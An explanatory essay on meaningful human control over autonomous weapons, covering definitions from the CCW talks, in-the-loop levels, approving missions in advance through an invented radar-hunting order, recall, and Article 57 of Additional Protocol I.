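# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons: approving missions in advance and recalling them after launch

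## Autonomous weapons and the moments at which a human can decide

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, mostly guns and missiles that protect ships and bases against incoming fire. Newer ones search for their targets. A loitering munition, for example, is an armed drone that can stay over an area until it finds a target, then destroy itself in striking it. Because no person chooses an autonomous weapon's individual targets, diplomats, soldiers, lawyers and campaigners have spent more than a decade debating what part people must keep in the attack.

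Debates about human control over autonomous weapons often involve two safeguards. Pre-authorisation means that a person approves the mission before launch, within limits on where the weapon may go and what it may hit. Recall means that a person can still end the mission after launch, by bringing the weapon back, diverting it or making it harmless. A mission can have one safeguard, both or neither.

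### What counts as autonomous

Much of the debate over autonomous weapons takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. Its member states discuss the subject in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which decides by consensus, so one determined state can hold up a text. The group calls these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Its working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a system as weapons and other parts that work together to find a target, choose it and engage it, with no human operator stepping in. An engagement is a single attack on a single target, and one mission may include several.

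The group added that a weapon still fits the description of an autonomous weapon even when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. This matters a good deal for pre-authorisation. If a commander restricts a drone to radars of a certain make, the drone has fewer possible targets but still selects which radar to attack.

The core of this definition is fairly uncontroversial. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, find the same test, selecting and engaging targets without human intervention, in the US Department of Defense, the Red Cross and the campaign for a ban. The edges are harder. Before the GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, the chair put some readings on record, which the UN transcript of that day preserves. What counts is what a system is capable of doing, whatever purpose its makers had in mind. On that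 reading a drone with an autonomous mode falls within the definition even if its makers meant crews to fly it by hand. The chair also separated a group of targets that the planners have themselves picked out, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the weapon does the picking. A weapon that picks from a class is autonomous. (Where the report will lead is open: in November, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the treaty's members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its legal status.)

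A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because its crew makes every decision to fire. British forces flew the Reaper, an American-built armed drone, mostly on long surveillance missions over Afghanistan, but by October 2012 they had also fired 293 Hellfire missiles from it. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) reprints a reply in which the government told Parliament that the Reaper "is not an autonomous system" because its weapons depended on commands from the flight crew.

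A homing missile is closer to an autonomous weapon, because a computer steers it after launch. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) describe a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft too far away to see, relying entirely on sensors and processors for information about the target. The pilot has still chosen that particular aircraft, whereas a commander who launches an autonomous weapon does not know which object it will hit, or sometimes whether it will hit anything.

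A weapon's autonomy is separate from whether a person can recall or stop it. With many homing missiles, known as "fire and forget" weapons, a person chooses the target but cannot call the missile back after launch. The defensive guns on a warship select targets automatically, but a sailor can switch them off.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, binds people who use weapons of any kind. Under the rule of distinction, attackers must tell civilians from fighters and civilian objects from military ones, and attack only fighters and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires them to take all feasible care to spare civilians, including calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Whether an attack complies with these rules depends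 on the facts at a particular place and time, so it matters when in a mission a person last checks those facts.

### One mission, from planning to impact

A commander might use a loitering munition to destroy air-defence radars in a border district. The munition carries a target profile, which is the set of sensor readings it treats as a target. In this example, the profile is a certain radar signal.

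| Stage | What happens | What a person can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Staff study the district, the likely targets and the civilians nearby | Whether to use an autonomous weapon there at all |
| Approval | A commander signs off the mission and its limits: types of target, area, duration, number of attacks | Whether the mission may go ahead, and within what bounds |
| Launch | The crew activates the munition and sends it off | Whether to hold it back in the light of fresh information |
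| Search | The munition circles and compares signals with its target profile | Whether to recall it |
| Target selection | A signal matches, and the software settles on one radar | Whether to approve or veto that radar, if the design includes such a step |
| Final approach | The munition dives | Whether to abort, up to the point of no return, after which no command can prevent the strike |
| Impact | The warhead explodes | Nothing about this strike, only whether to send another munition |

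Humans are bound to be involved at the start because, as Article 36 observed, nobody envisages an autonomous weapon without some mission parameters set by a human. Once the weapon starts searching, people can take part only if the designers built in a communication link, the link works, and someone is at the other end.

People have fewer options as the mission goes on. During planning, a commander can consider whether the radars are worth destroying, whether another weapon would do it with less risk, and which streets to leave out of the mission. Once the weapon is diving, the person watching can only decide whether to stop the attack. But that person may know something the planners could not, such as that a bus has just pulled up next to the radar.

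Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute, would start the timeline even earlier, with the developers who set the limits of the software's behaviour. Trabucco thinks the debate focuses too much on the operator at the moment of attack, who may be unable to keep pace with a fast system or stay alert through hours of watching a slow one. Choices made long before an attack, such as restricting autonomous weapons to open sea and empty desert, may protect civilians better than a tired operator can. That seems right, but it does not help with the bus, because no developer can know who will be on a given street on the day of an attack.

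### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often sort weapons by the person's role in the loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves the particular target. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, the weapon attacks on its own and no one can intervene.

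The terms stretch easily. A commander who approved the mission last night can claim a place in some larger loop, and Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute roughly that view to the Dutch government, which located human control at the planning stage and spoke of a "wider loop". A finer scale leaves less room for this. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey proposed five levels, running from most human control to least, and Amoroso and Tamburrini restate them with some changes to the last two:

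1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets under the eye of a person who can override its choices and abort the attack.
5. A program selects and attacks targets on the basis of mission goals that people set at planning or activation, and no one has any further part.

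Levels one to three keep a human in the loop, level four puts the human on it, and level five leaves the human out.

If the person does nothing, a level-three weapon does not attack, but a level-four weapon does. Trabucco gives an imaginary case that shows how easily a crew could mistake one level for the other. A drone finds enemy forces in a moving vehicle, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and sends its operators a request to authorise a strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. Two seconds later the drone fires, and six noncombatants die. The request for authorisation looked like level three, but the software would fire if nobody answered, so the operator had only a veto for about fourteen seconds.

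A mission that people only approve in advance is at level five, however carefully they weighed the approval, because they set the goals and have no further part after launch. A power to abort raises the mission to level four, but only if someone is supervising and the command can arrive in time. A mission can therefore begin at level four and drop to level five during the flight, when jamming cuts the radio link or the munition passes the point of no return. It is more accurate to assign a level to each stretch of the flight than to the weapon.

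Amoroso and Tamburrini consider level five incompatible with proper human control. They would make levels one and two the default and allow level four as an internationally agreed exception, chiefly for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles against incoming fire, such as the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome. They treat a weapon's ability to loiter as a reason to require more human control, because the conditions that justified activating it may change while it searches. By their standard, a recall button would not by itself make a pre-authorised munition acceptable if it searches for whatever targets turn up. They base this demanding position on three purposes of human control: catching errors before they kill civilians, keeping someone accountable, and leaving life-and-death decisions to a moral agent.

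### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The usual name for the standard in dispute is meaningful human control: the demand that people keep enough knowledge, judgement and power over each use of a weapon to answer for its effects. The phrase entered diplomacy through the 2013 paper by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law. (Amoroso and Tamburrini note an earlier use, by a writer on robotic warfare named Adams, in 2001–02.)

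Article 36 was responding to a contradiction in British policy. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. In 2011, however, the Ministry of Defence had published a doctrine note which described it as "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a drone that fires on the strength of its own sensors. The ministry thought the step could be lawful if the system assessed the legal rules properly. Article 36 wanted the government to spell out what its promise contained, and proposed a minimum of its own:

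- *Information.* The operator and the planners need adequate knowledge of the target area, of why a given object has come up as a target, of the mission's objectives, and of the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there.
- *Action.* A human operator should have to do something positive to start the attack.
- *Accountability.* Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

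Article 36 attached all of this to *individual attacks*. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that people were already using the phrase without that qualifier and might mean control over attacks, weapons or certain functions of weapons. The qualifier matters greatly for pre-authorisation, because a commander who approves a mission with a dozen engagements controls the mission in some sense, but not necessarily each attack. Article 36 accepted that an individual attack might include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration. It also wrote that setting mission parameters was "clearly not sufficient".

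None of the three elements mentions a power to stop the weapon, which is odd given how the debate has gone since. That requirement came in May 2014, when the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars critical of these weapons, told CCW delegates that a commander must have a means to suspend or abort an attack rapidly.

Horowitz and Scharre, writing for a Washington think tank the following year, thought this was a mistake. Their version of meaningful human control requires people to make informed and conscious decisions, with enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, using a weapon that engineers have tested and operators have trained on. It does not require the ability to intervene after launch. They point out that people have never been able to take back a projectile, and that requirements to abort or retarget a launched weapon "lack feasibility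 and precedent in warfare". In their view, a definition of control that almost no weapon in history has met cannot be used to identify what is new about autonomy. They argue that operators of fire-and-forget weapons have effective control because those operators understand how the weapon will behave.

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the CCW meeting of April 2016, Roff and Moyes (Moyes was managing partner of Article 36) restore intervention as a key element of control. They list "timely human action and a potential for timely intervention" alongside predictable technology, accurate information and accountability, and insist that a weapon must not move from one attack to the next without a human order. But they say "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the possible harm.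 Where a person would be too slow, they allow another system or process to intervene, so an automatic cut-off might qualify.

The disagreement is narrower than the two lists suggest, and it depends on how much time passes between the human decision and the strike. The argument from precedent is strong for a stone or a shell, which lands soon after someone decides where to send it, so the scene has little time to change. It is much weaker for a munition that searches for hours, because the facts behind the approval may no longer hold when the software selects a target. Horowitz and Scharre partly concede this when they explain how people control defensive systems that stay switched on and fire by themselves, since they include the operator who watches in real time and can turn the system off.

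## What a human approves before the mission begins

Air forces already make most of the decisions in an ordinary strike before the aircraft takes off. *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 post by Merel Ekelhof on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a routine mission, drawing on conversations with more than fifty practitioners. An F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off the pilot receives a target package containing a description of the compound, its coordinates, the points to aim at, an estimate of the civilian harm, a recommended choice of weapons and the weather forecast. Military staff, including intelligence officers and legal advisers, have already vetted the target. The bombs steer themselves by satellite signals, so the pilot flies to within range, waits for the computer to suggest when to release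 them, and presses a switch. The pilot will probably never see the compound in that weather, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law at any point.

An approval for an autonomous weapon needs most of the same information, but nobody can supply the target's coordinates, so the commander has to set limits on the weapon instead. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), whoever activates the weapon must assess every strike it might make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change. The ICRC concludes that this assessment is possible only under strict limits, which reduce the number of possible outcomes.

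### A named target, a group or a class

How much the weapon chooses depends on whether the commander has approved a named target, a specific group of targets or a whole class. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, reviews eighty years of American examples in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

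Ekelhof's pilot had a named target, so the bomb only had to steer to it. With the CBU-105, a dispenser that American forces used in Iraq in 2003, a person chooses a specific cluster of armoured vehicles but not the individual vehicles to attack. The dispenser flies to the cluster and releases forty small munitions, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to find and attack a vehicle within an area of roughly 1,500 by 500 feet. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous.

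Approving a class of targets leaves far more undecided. After the 1991 Gulf War, American engineers developed a small munition called LOCAAS to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles and destroy anything whose signature matched its library of approved targets. That box is about 2,300 times the size of the CBU-105's patch. LOCAAS passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it, because they feared unintended attacks, especially in wider or longer searches.

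What people know about the area matters more than its size. When a CBU-105 is used, someone has already located the target vehicles and has some idea of what is near them. With LOCAAS, the commander approves a description of the target, and the weapon searches the area for anything that matches. Richard Moyes, in Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020), distinguishes weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from weapons that apply it to a "what". An artillery crew needs no formal description of its target, because someone has already specified the target as a place and a time.

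Planners can obscure this distinction by describing a class as if it were a group. "The four launchers that a satellite photographed at the crossroads this morning" is a group. "The enemy brigade's launchers" also sounds like a group, but if nobody knows where they are, it is a class, because the weapon has to search for anything that fits the description. Reviewers can check whether a person has located the objects in an approval, and how long ago.

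### What each limit can and cannot do

A target profile prevents attacks on anything that looks different to the weapon's sensors, but it cannot guarantee that everything matching the profile is a lawful target. Moyes illustrates the problem with landmines, the simplest case. An anti-personnel mine may explode under any weight above 10 kilograms, so its profile includes children and livestock as well as soldiers. A threshold of 150 kilograms excludes people on foot but still includes farm vehicles. More sophisticated sensors reduce this mismatch but do not remove it. For example, a weapon that homes in on engine heat will find any civilian cars nearby. Designers can tighten the profile, but the weapon will then miss real targets whose signatures differ slightly from the stored one.

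Radars suit this method better than most targets. The ICRC counts them, along with tanks and warships, among objects that are military "by nature", because their contribution to the fighting changes little from hour to hour. It contrasts them with ordinary trucks that soldiers have taken over, which may look just like trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

Limiting the area in which a weapon may operate keeps it away from places the planners have excluded and lets them study the rest. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, suggest putting schools, hospitals and other likely gathering places on a no-strike list. But the software relies only on its map, which won't show a clinic that opened last week. If the enemy feeds it false satellite signals, the munition may also leave the permitted area while calculating that it is still inside.

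Commanders should limit the search time as well as the area, rather than let a weapon search until its fuel runs out. A shorter search gives the district less time to change, though even a short search carries some risk, because a bus can pull up beside a radar in seconds. LOCAAS could search a larger area when the search box was closer, because it arrived with more fuel. Without a time limit, a munition would therefore search longest when the search area was closest.

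A cap on the number of engagements limits the total damage from a mistake, though it doesn't make any single strike more likely to be right. Planners must also decide how many strikes they want, because destroying a fifth radar may be worth much less than destroying the first. A loitering munition can attack only once, since the attack destroys it, but a commander who launches ten of them has approved ten engagements.

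Finally, the commander can set conditions for stopping the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues describe fail-safes that make a weapon shut down, destroy itself or return to a set place when it malfunctions or strays outside its limits. These work only for conditions that the weapon can detect, and a munition's sensors cannot detect a ceasefire.

Re-authorisation partly solves this problem. The mission stops at a set time, or after a set number of attacks, unless a person approves more. Work quotes a 2012 Pentagon directive with a similar provision, under which a weapon unable to finish in the time its commander intended should end the engagement or "seek additional human operator input". Re-authorisation replaces one long approval with several short ones, so each decision can take account of what people have learned since launch. It also requires a radio link. Work thinks a link could have solved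 the problem with LOCAAS, but would have added cost and created new weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

Re-authorisation is worth having only if the mission ends when nobody renews it and the officer has current information about the area. If the mission continues by default, the first approval in effect covers all of it. An officer who sees only a dot on a map and a fuel reading can renew the mission, but knows no more about the civilians below than the planners did.

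### Controls beyond the weapon's own settings

All the limits so far are settings of the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues drew up a scheme for the ICRC and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, in which these settings are one of three types of control. The other two are control over the environment and control through human–machine interaction. The scheme resulted from a workshop they held in June 2019, where experts tried out fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air, varying the targets, the sensors and the presence of civilians.

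Control over the environment means choosing a suitable place for the weapon to operate, or changing the place to make it suitable. Navies declare exclusion zones and warn civilian ships to keep out. On land, soldiers can put up fences and warning signs. Control through human–machine interaction means that people watch the weapon once it is active and can veto a target or switch it off. This depends on training and on a display that shows them the information they need.

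Boulanin and colleagues found no single combination that suited every mission, but thought most missions would need all three types. Where one type is weak, the others have to be stricter. They would allow a weapon that targets objects to operate unsupervised only in narrow circumstances, where its settings and surroundings already make the user reasonably certain that no protected people or objects are at risk.

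This scheme is hard to apply to a radar-hunting mission over enemy territory. The attacker cannot fence off the district, and the enemy may jam the radio link, so limits on the environment and human supervision can add little control. Control then depends almost entirely on the weapon's settings. Commanders are most likely to want missions approved in advance where these other controls are weakest.

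Supervision also needs a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of humans a robotic mission requires:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

If each warhead counts as a payload, one munition needs three people and fifty need 101. Work makes a similar point about the CBU-105, whose forty small munitions would need forty operators, each with a few seconds to permit or abort an attack. He considers a general requirement for real-time supervision unrealistic and warns that it could push commanders back to unguided weapons that do more damage.

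### An approval order for a radar-hunting munition

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt (2023) proposes recording such an approval in a document called an advance control directive. It would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather in which people can rely on it, the missions the commander authorises, the legal rules that apply, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also set out who is responsible for which functions, the safety procedures, what to do with a damaged machine, and what records to keep.

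The following invented order follows that outline. A commander wants to destroy mobile air-defence radars in a border district before friendly aircraft cross it at 05:00. Intelligence officers believe that three or four are moving through farmland but cannot say exactly where. The commander therefore cannot name a specific target and is considering a class of targets instead.

The staff begin with the weapon's record. In 200 trial runs, the munition dived at the right type of radar 188 times, at a decoy nine times and at a civilian weather radar three times. Knowing what caused the last three errors is more useful to the commander than the overall success rate of 94%. All three involved one recent model of weather radar, and the district's airfield has one. The engineers cannot fix the profile by tonight, so the commander sets the area limit to exclude the airfield. The staff also report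 that a curfew keeps most people indoors until 05:00 and that a few dozen farmhouses stand among the fields.

The commander settles on these limits, which technicians turn into values that the munition's software can check:

| Limit | What the commander approves | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One type of air-defence radar, only while it is transmitting | Whether the signal's frequency and pulses match the stored profile |
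| Area | A rectangle of farmland, 12 by 8 kilometres, without the airfield; no strike within 300 metres of a mapped building | The estimated positions of the munition and the signal against a list of coordinates |
| Time | Search from 02:00 to 03:00 | The onboard clock |
| Engagements | One munition and one strike; another launch needs a new order | Nothing, because the launch crew enforces this limit |
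| Re-authorisation | Thirty more minutes if the duty officer has fresh surveillance of the area and renews the approval | Whether a valid coded message arrives before 03:00 |
| Stopping | No attack if navigation becomes unreliable or a sensor fails | Error estimates and self-tests |

The condition "while it is transmitting" means the commander must also decide what the munition does if the signal stops during its dive, since radar crews switch off when they suspect an attack. The software can either break off or continue towards the place where it last detected the signal. The commander chooses to break off, because a truck-mounted radar may drive away, and the munition could then hit an empty patch of road or people who have just arrived there.

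Next, the staff check the translation, because a single wrong digit in a coordinate could put a village inside the rectangle. A second officer reads the values back from the munition and compares them with the order, and the staff run the mission in simulation. Devitt proposes that the commander, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts do much of this work together, well before the operation.

The commander signs the approval, with advice from a legal adviser. Ekelhof notes that in crewed missions, the risk to civilians helps determine how senior the person who authorizes a strike must be. The same rule would make sense for autonomous missions. Devitt wants the person who signs to know the weapon intimately. Higher commanders could work from a summary of the main decision points, but would still have to understand it and accept ultimate responsibility.

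At 01:40 a surveillance photograph shows that several families have pitched tents beside a canal in the western part of the rectangle. The commander removes that part and signs the new version, and the technicians load and check it again. The crew launches the munition, and at 02:35 it picks up a matching signal more than 300 metres from any building on its map and dives.

Investigators may later want to know why a loitering munition attacked. Australia, whose system of control Devitt uses as a case study, requires an auditable trail of the decisions behind a use of force. Devitt also expects an autonomous system to provide its own records when it regains contact, but a loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks. Unless it transmitted data before impact, investigators will have only the records people kept on the ground: both versions of the order, the trial results, the photograph,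 the loaded settings, and the names and times of everyone who signed or checked them.

### The case for deciding in advance

Devitt's argument for such a document starts from the same problem as Trabucco's, that operators cannot keep up with a fast weapon or stay alert through a slow mission. Devitt adds that one person may have to watch many machines at once. Training can speed up quick reactions to some extent, but careful moral reasoning cannot be hurried. Devitt would therefore move that reasoning to the planning stage, where staff can use simulation to slow down a fast engagement or compress a long patrol until a person can follow each decision.

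The model comes from advance care directives in medicine, which patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments, such as tube feeding, that doctors might otherwise give them once they can no longer decide. The law gives such a directive more weight if the patient was well informed and discussed it with doctors repeatedly. Devitt applies the same test to commanders, arguing that one who receives partial or slanted information has not really authorised what follows, even if they signed.

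Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* similarly concludes that the limits commanders set "can be more impactful than last-minute interventions". In the invented order, for example, leaving out the airfield removes the danger to the weather radar for the entire mission, whereas an operator with a veto would have to notice the mistake during the dive.

Ekelhof's F-16 mission seems to support the same view. If the pilot just flies to a point and presses a switch when the computer suggests it, critics who demand a thoughtful human at the moment of attack are demanding something many crewed missions lack. Ekelhof thinks armed forces distribute control among the people who set objectives, vet targets, estimate civilian harm and fly the aircraft, so it is a mistake to look for it in one person at one moment. Wood (2025) defends a related philosophical idea in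 *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, that people can use such systems to extend their own will and still be responsible for the results.

The F-16 case is a good argument for approving named targets in advance and a fairly good one for approving groups that somebody has recently located, but it gives less support to approving a class of targets. The pilot had little to decide because other people had already examined that particular compound, chosen the aim points and estimated the harm to its neighbours. When a commander approves a class, nobody in the chain has made those judgements about the object that the weapon eventually hits. Boulanin and colleagues cite Ekelhof's work and accept that control is spread across many people, but they insist that earlier involvement cannot replace measures at the point of use that allow judgement about a specific attack.

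Devitt admits a weakness in the medical comparison. Plenty of evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to produce the outcomes that matter to patients, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and few people can imagine them in enough detail beforehand. Devitt replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a small set of actions, and that it will not depart from what the commander authorised. But keeping strictly to the authorisation is part of the problem when circumstances differ from what the commander assumed. A doctor or relative at the bedside can notice that a patient's situation differs from what the directive assumed and ask what the patient would have wanted. Nobody can do the same for a munition unless they are watching over a working link.

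Some people would object to approving a class even if the weapon never made a mistake, because they think a person should decide on each death. *Autonomous control is human control*, another post on the Red Cross blog, suggests treating a minimum of human involvement as a requirement separate from the question of control. That would make the debate clearer, because better profiles and tighter limits address the worry about mistakes but not the belief that a human being should make the choice.

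### Vague orders, bulk approvals and limits that software cannot express

Suppose the commander had approved attacks on "enemy air-defence assets in the border district until further notice". The order would have been signed and filed, but the technicians would have had to decide which signals to include and when to stop, so they, rather than the commander, would really have approved the attacks.

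Precise wording can hide the same fault. An order may name one type of radar while the software responds to a pattern it learned from examples, which nobody can put into words. Moyes (2019) wants to prohibit systems whose target profiles come from machine learning in such a way that commanders do not know what triggers them. Devitt gives the example of software that reports 95% confidence that an object is an enemy truck. The figure measures how well the image fits the model, and the object could still be a cardboard cut-out with painted wheels. According to the ICRC, a commander who activates a weapon without knowing what besides the intended target might set it off is carrying out an indiscriminate attack.

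Even a good form can become worthless when an officer has too many orders to review. Sixty orders in a four-hour shift leave four minutes for each, which is not enough to discover that three failed trials all involved the same weather radar. Devitt expects the first directive for any weapon to be laborious and later ones to draw on a growing library of documents. That would save time, but it would also make it easy to copy last week's order and change the date. Boulanin and colleagues warn about the same habit in systems where a person must approve each target. If people rubber-stamp what the computer proposes, they write, the weapon is effectively an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled.

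The pressure to approve quickly is likely to grow. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that an executive at Palantir, which built the Maven AI system, called Maven "instrumental" to American operations in Iran. Heavy use of such software does not prove that commanders approve its suggestions without checking them, but Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* calls for rules to prevent AI systems from becoming the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. A simple safeguard would be to limit how many missions one officer may approve in a shift, though Devitt's list of contents does not include such a limit.

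Some limits cannot be written into the software. A commander may want to forbid any strike that would cause excessive harm to civilians, but no sensor can measure whether harm is excessive. That depends on who is nearby and how much the target matters at that moment, and this radar will matter much less once the friendly aircraft have passed. As a substitute, the invented order forbids strikes within 300 metres of any mapped building. This rule would prevent an attack on a radar parked beside an empty barn but allow one beside a family who pitched their tent at 02:10, after the last photograph was taken.

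Planners can make such cases rarer by choosing targets and places where the question rarely arises. The ICRC would require this by limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature and to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The order for the border district names an acceptable target, but the area would not meet the ICRC's limits because families are asleep in the farmhouses.

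## Whether approval before launch satisfies the law of war

The ICRC's strict limits on targets and places are partly a proposal for a future treaty, but the commander in the border district has to obey the law already in force. The rule most relevant to advance approval is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Its drafters were not thinking of autonomous weapons, and lawyers disagree about whether it requires anything more than a careful decision before launch.

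### What Article 57 requires

Quéguiner (2006) goes through the article clause by clause in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*. Paragraph 1 requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Paragraph 2 requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to hold back if they expect that harm to be excessive. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit.

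Under a separate clause on changes of circumstance, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

Quéguiner argues that the duty of constant care has legal force of its own, separate from the detailed duties that follow it. It covers "military operations", which include troop movements and manoeuvres before any fighting, while the detailed duties apply only to attacks. On this view, the commander of a loitering munition owes civilians care the whole time it searches for a target, even if the attack has arguably not begun.

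Several military powers have not ratified the Protocol, among them the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Iran. Customary law binds them instead, through rules that states generally follow because they believe the law obliges them to. The ICRC finds a customary counterpart to each of the main duties in Article 57. The US Air Force copied the wording of the duty to cancel into its own guidance in 1976, before diplomats had adopted the Protocol. The ICRC's customary wording requires a party to do "everything feasible" to cancel, whereas the Protocol's clause on cancelling has no such qualifier. The difference may matter little in practice, since nobody can cancel an attack they have no means of stopping.

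### Who has to notice

Unlike the clause on planning, which specifies whom it binds, the clause on cancelling an attack does not specify who must notice the problem. Quéguiner applies the cancelling clause at every level of command, and above all to those carrying out the attack, because they may learn things the planners could not have known.

Two episodes from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia show how this works. On 14 April, planners began to doubt that a convoy they had already attacked was military. They suspended the operation for more than twenty minutes, sent a slower aircraft to check, and cancelled all further attacks when they heard that the convoy included civilian vehicles. In the other episode, a pilot who had launched a guided weapon at a radar noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into some woods.

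A loitering munition has no pilot to notice the church. Its software may register a second object beside the radar, but the legal duties fall on people, and the object is not apparent to anyone until a person sees the data. In the border district, that person might be an analyst who opens a new photograph at 02:20 and finds another tent. The analyst may have no authority to recall the munition, but can telephone the duty officer. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the duty to cancel an attack binds only those with the authority and the practical possibility to do so.

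If the munition transmits nothing and nobody photographs the district again, nothing becomes apparent and the duty to cancel never arises. Taken alone, the clause would therefore give an army a reason not to look, but other duties make it harder to avoid looking. Quéguiner cites another writer's view that attackers must update their information if time has passed between the decision and the attack. He also gives the example of a tank driver ordered to destroy a bridge who sees that fleeing civilians have taken refuge under it. The driver must at least suspend the attack, and may not continue in "wilful blindness" by assuming that the planners allowed for them. It would be strange if a commander could avoid the same duty by using a weapon with no crew.

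### What "feasible" excuses

The ICRC defines a feasible precaution as one that is practically possible in the circumstances, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. Its online casebook lists some of the factors, including the protection of the attacker's own forces, the availability of alternatives, and the need to keep certain weapons for later, more important targets. A commander could therefore refuse to send a crewed aircraft to inspect each radar if the enemy would probably shoot it down.

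Feasibility also depends on which weapons an army owns. Quéguiner finds that a state has no duty to buy the most precise weapons, even if it can afford them, but that once it has them, it must use them where practically possible. If the same reasoning applies to recall, a state has no duty to develop a munition that it can call back. But a state that has both kinds would need a reason to launch the one it cannot recall, such as good evidence that the radio link would not work in that district.

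The ICRC goes further, arguing that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse an attacker from a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If a munition selects and strikes a target too quickly for anyone to intervene, the commander cannot plead that intervention was impossible when a slower, supervised weapon could have done the job with less risk to civilians. This argument does not depend on the duty to cancel, so even if nobody could have stopped the strike at 02:35, investigators can still ask why the commander chose that weapon at 01:30.

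### One attack or many

Article 57 regulates "attacks", but a commander who launches ten munitions on one order might be making one attack or ten. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree. In its own view, each time a weapon selects and engages a specific target is a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. It compares this timing with the CCW's protocol on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

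How long the duty to cancel lasts depends on when the attack begins. If the attack begins at activation, the duty lasts for the whole search, and an officer who hears about the new tent at 02:20 must recall the munition if possible. If the attack begins only when the software selects a radar, the duty applies for just the last few seconds, and before then civilians are protected only by the vaguer duty of constant care.

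The number of attacks affects proportionality, which compares civilian harm with military advantage. Several states, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, assess the advantage of an attack "as a whole". Quéguiner gives the example of an army that wants to stop an enemy advance by destroying every bridge over a river. Destroying one bridge achieves little, so the crew attacking it might think the civilian harm excessive, although the whole operation could be proportionate. The ICRC accepts similar reasoning for loitering munitions sent against radars in a single operation against an air-defence system. But the operation must have definite limits, and unrelated strikes need separate justifications.

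Suppose that friendly aircraft can cross the border district only if three radars are destroyed. Two stand in empty fields, and the third is beside a farmhouse where a strike would probably kill two people. Destroying the third radar achieves very little by itself, but it opens the route if the other two are also destroyed, so the commander may judge the expected deaths proportionate. If the first munition, aimed at a radar in a field, misses and no other can destroy that radar in time, the route will stay closed even if the third radar is destroyed, and the expected deaths will no longer be justified.

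Treating the strikes as a whole makes the case for each one depend on the success of the others, which the commander cannot know before launch. So although this reasoning seems to favour approval in advance, because it lets the commander make one overall judgement, a commander who relies on it has more need of a way to stop the third munition.

### The case for a careful approval, and the case for reassessment

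Horowitz and Scharre's argument from precedent can also be made in legal terms, since nobody reads Article 57 as a ban on artillery. The duties to verify the target, choose the weapon and weigh the harm fall on those who plan or decide on an attack, and they must judge from the information reasonably available at the time. If the commander has studied the district, limited the search to an hour at night and reasonably concluded that every possible strike would be lawful, the commander has done what the law requires. If the attack then kills a family that turned up unexpectedly, their deaths do not make it unlawful.

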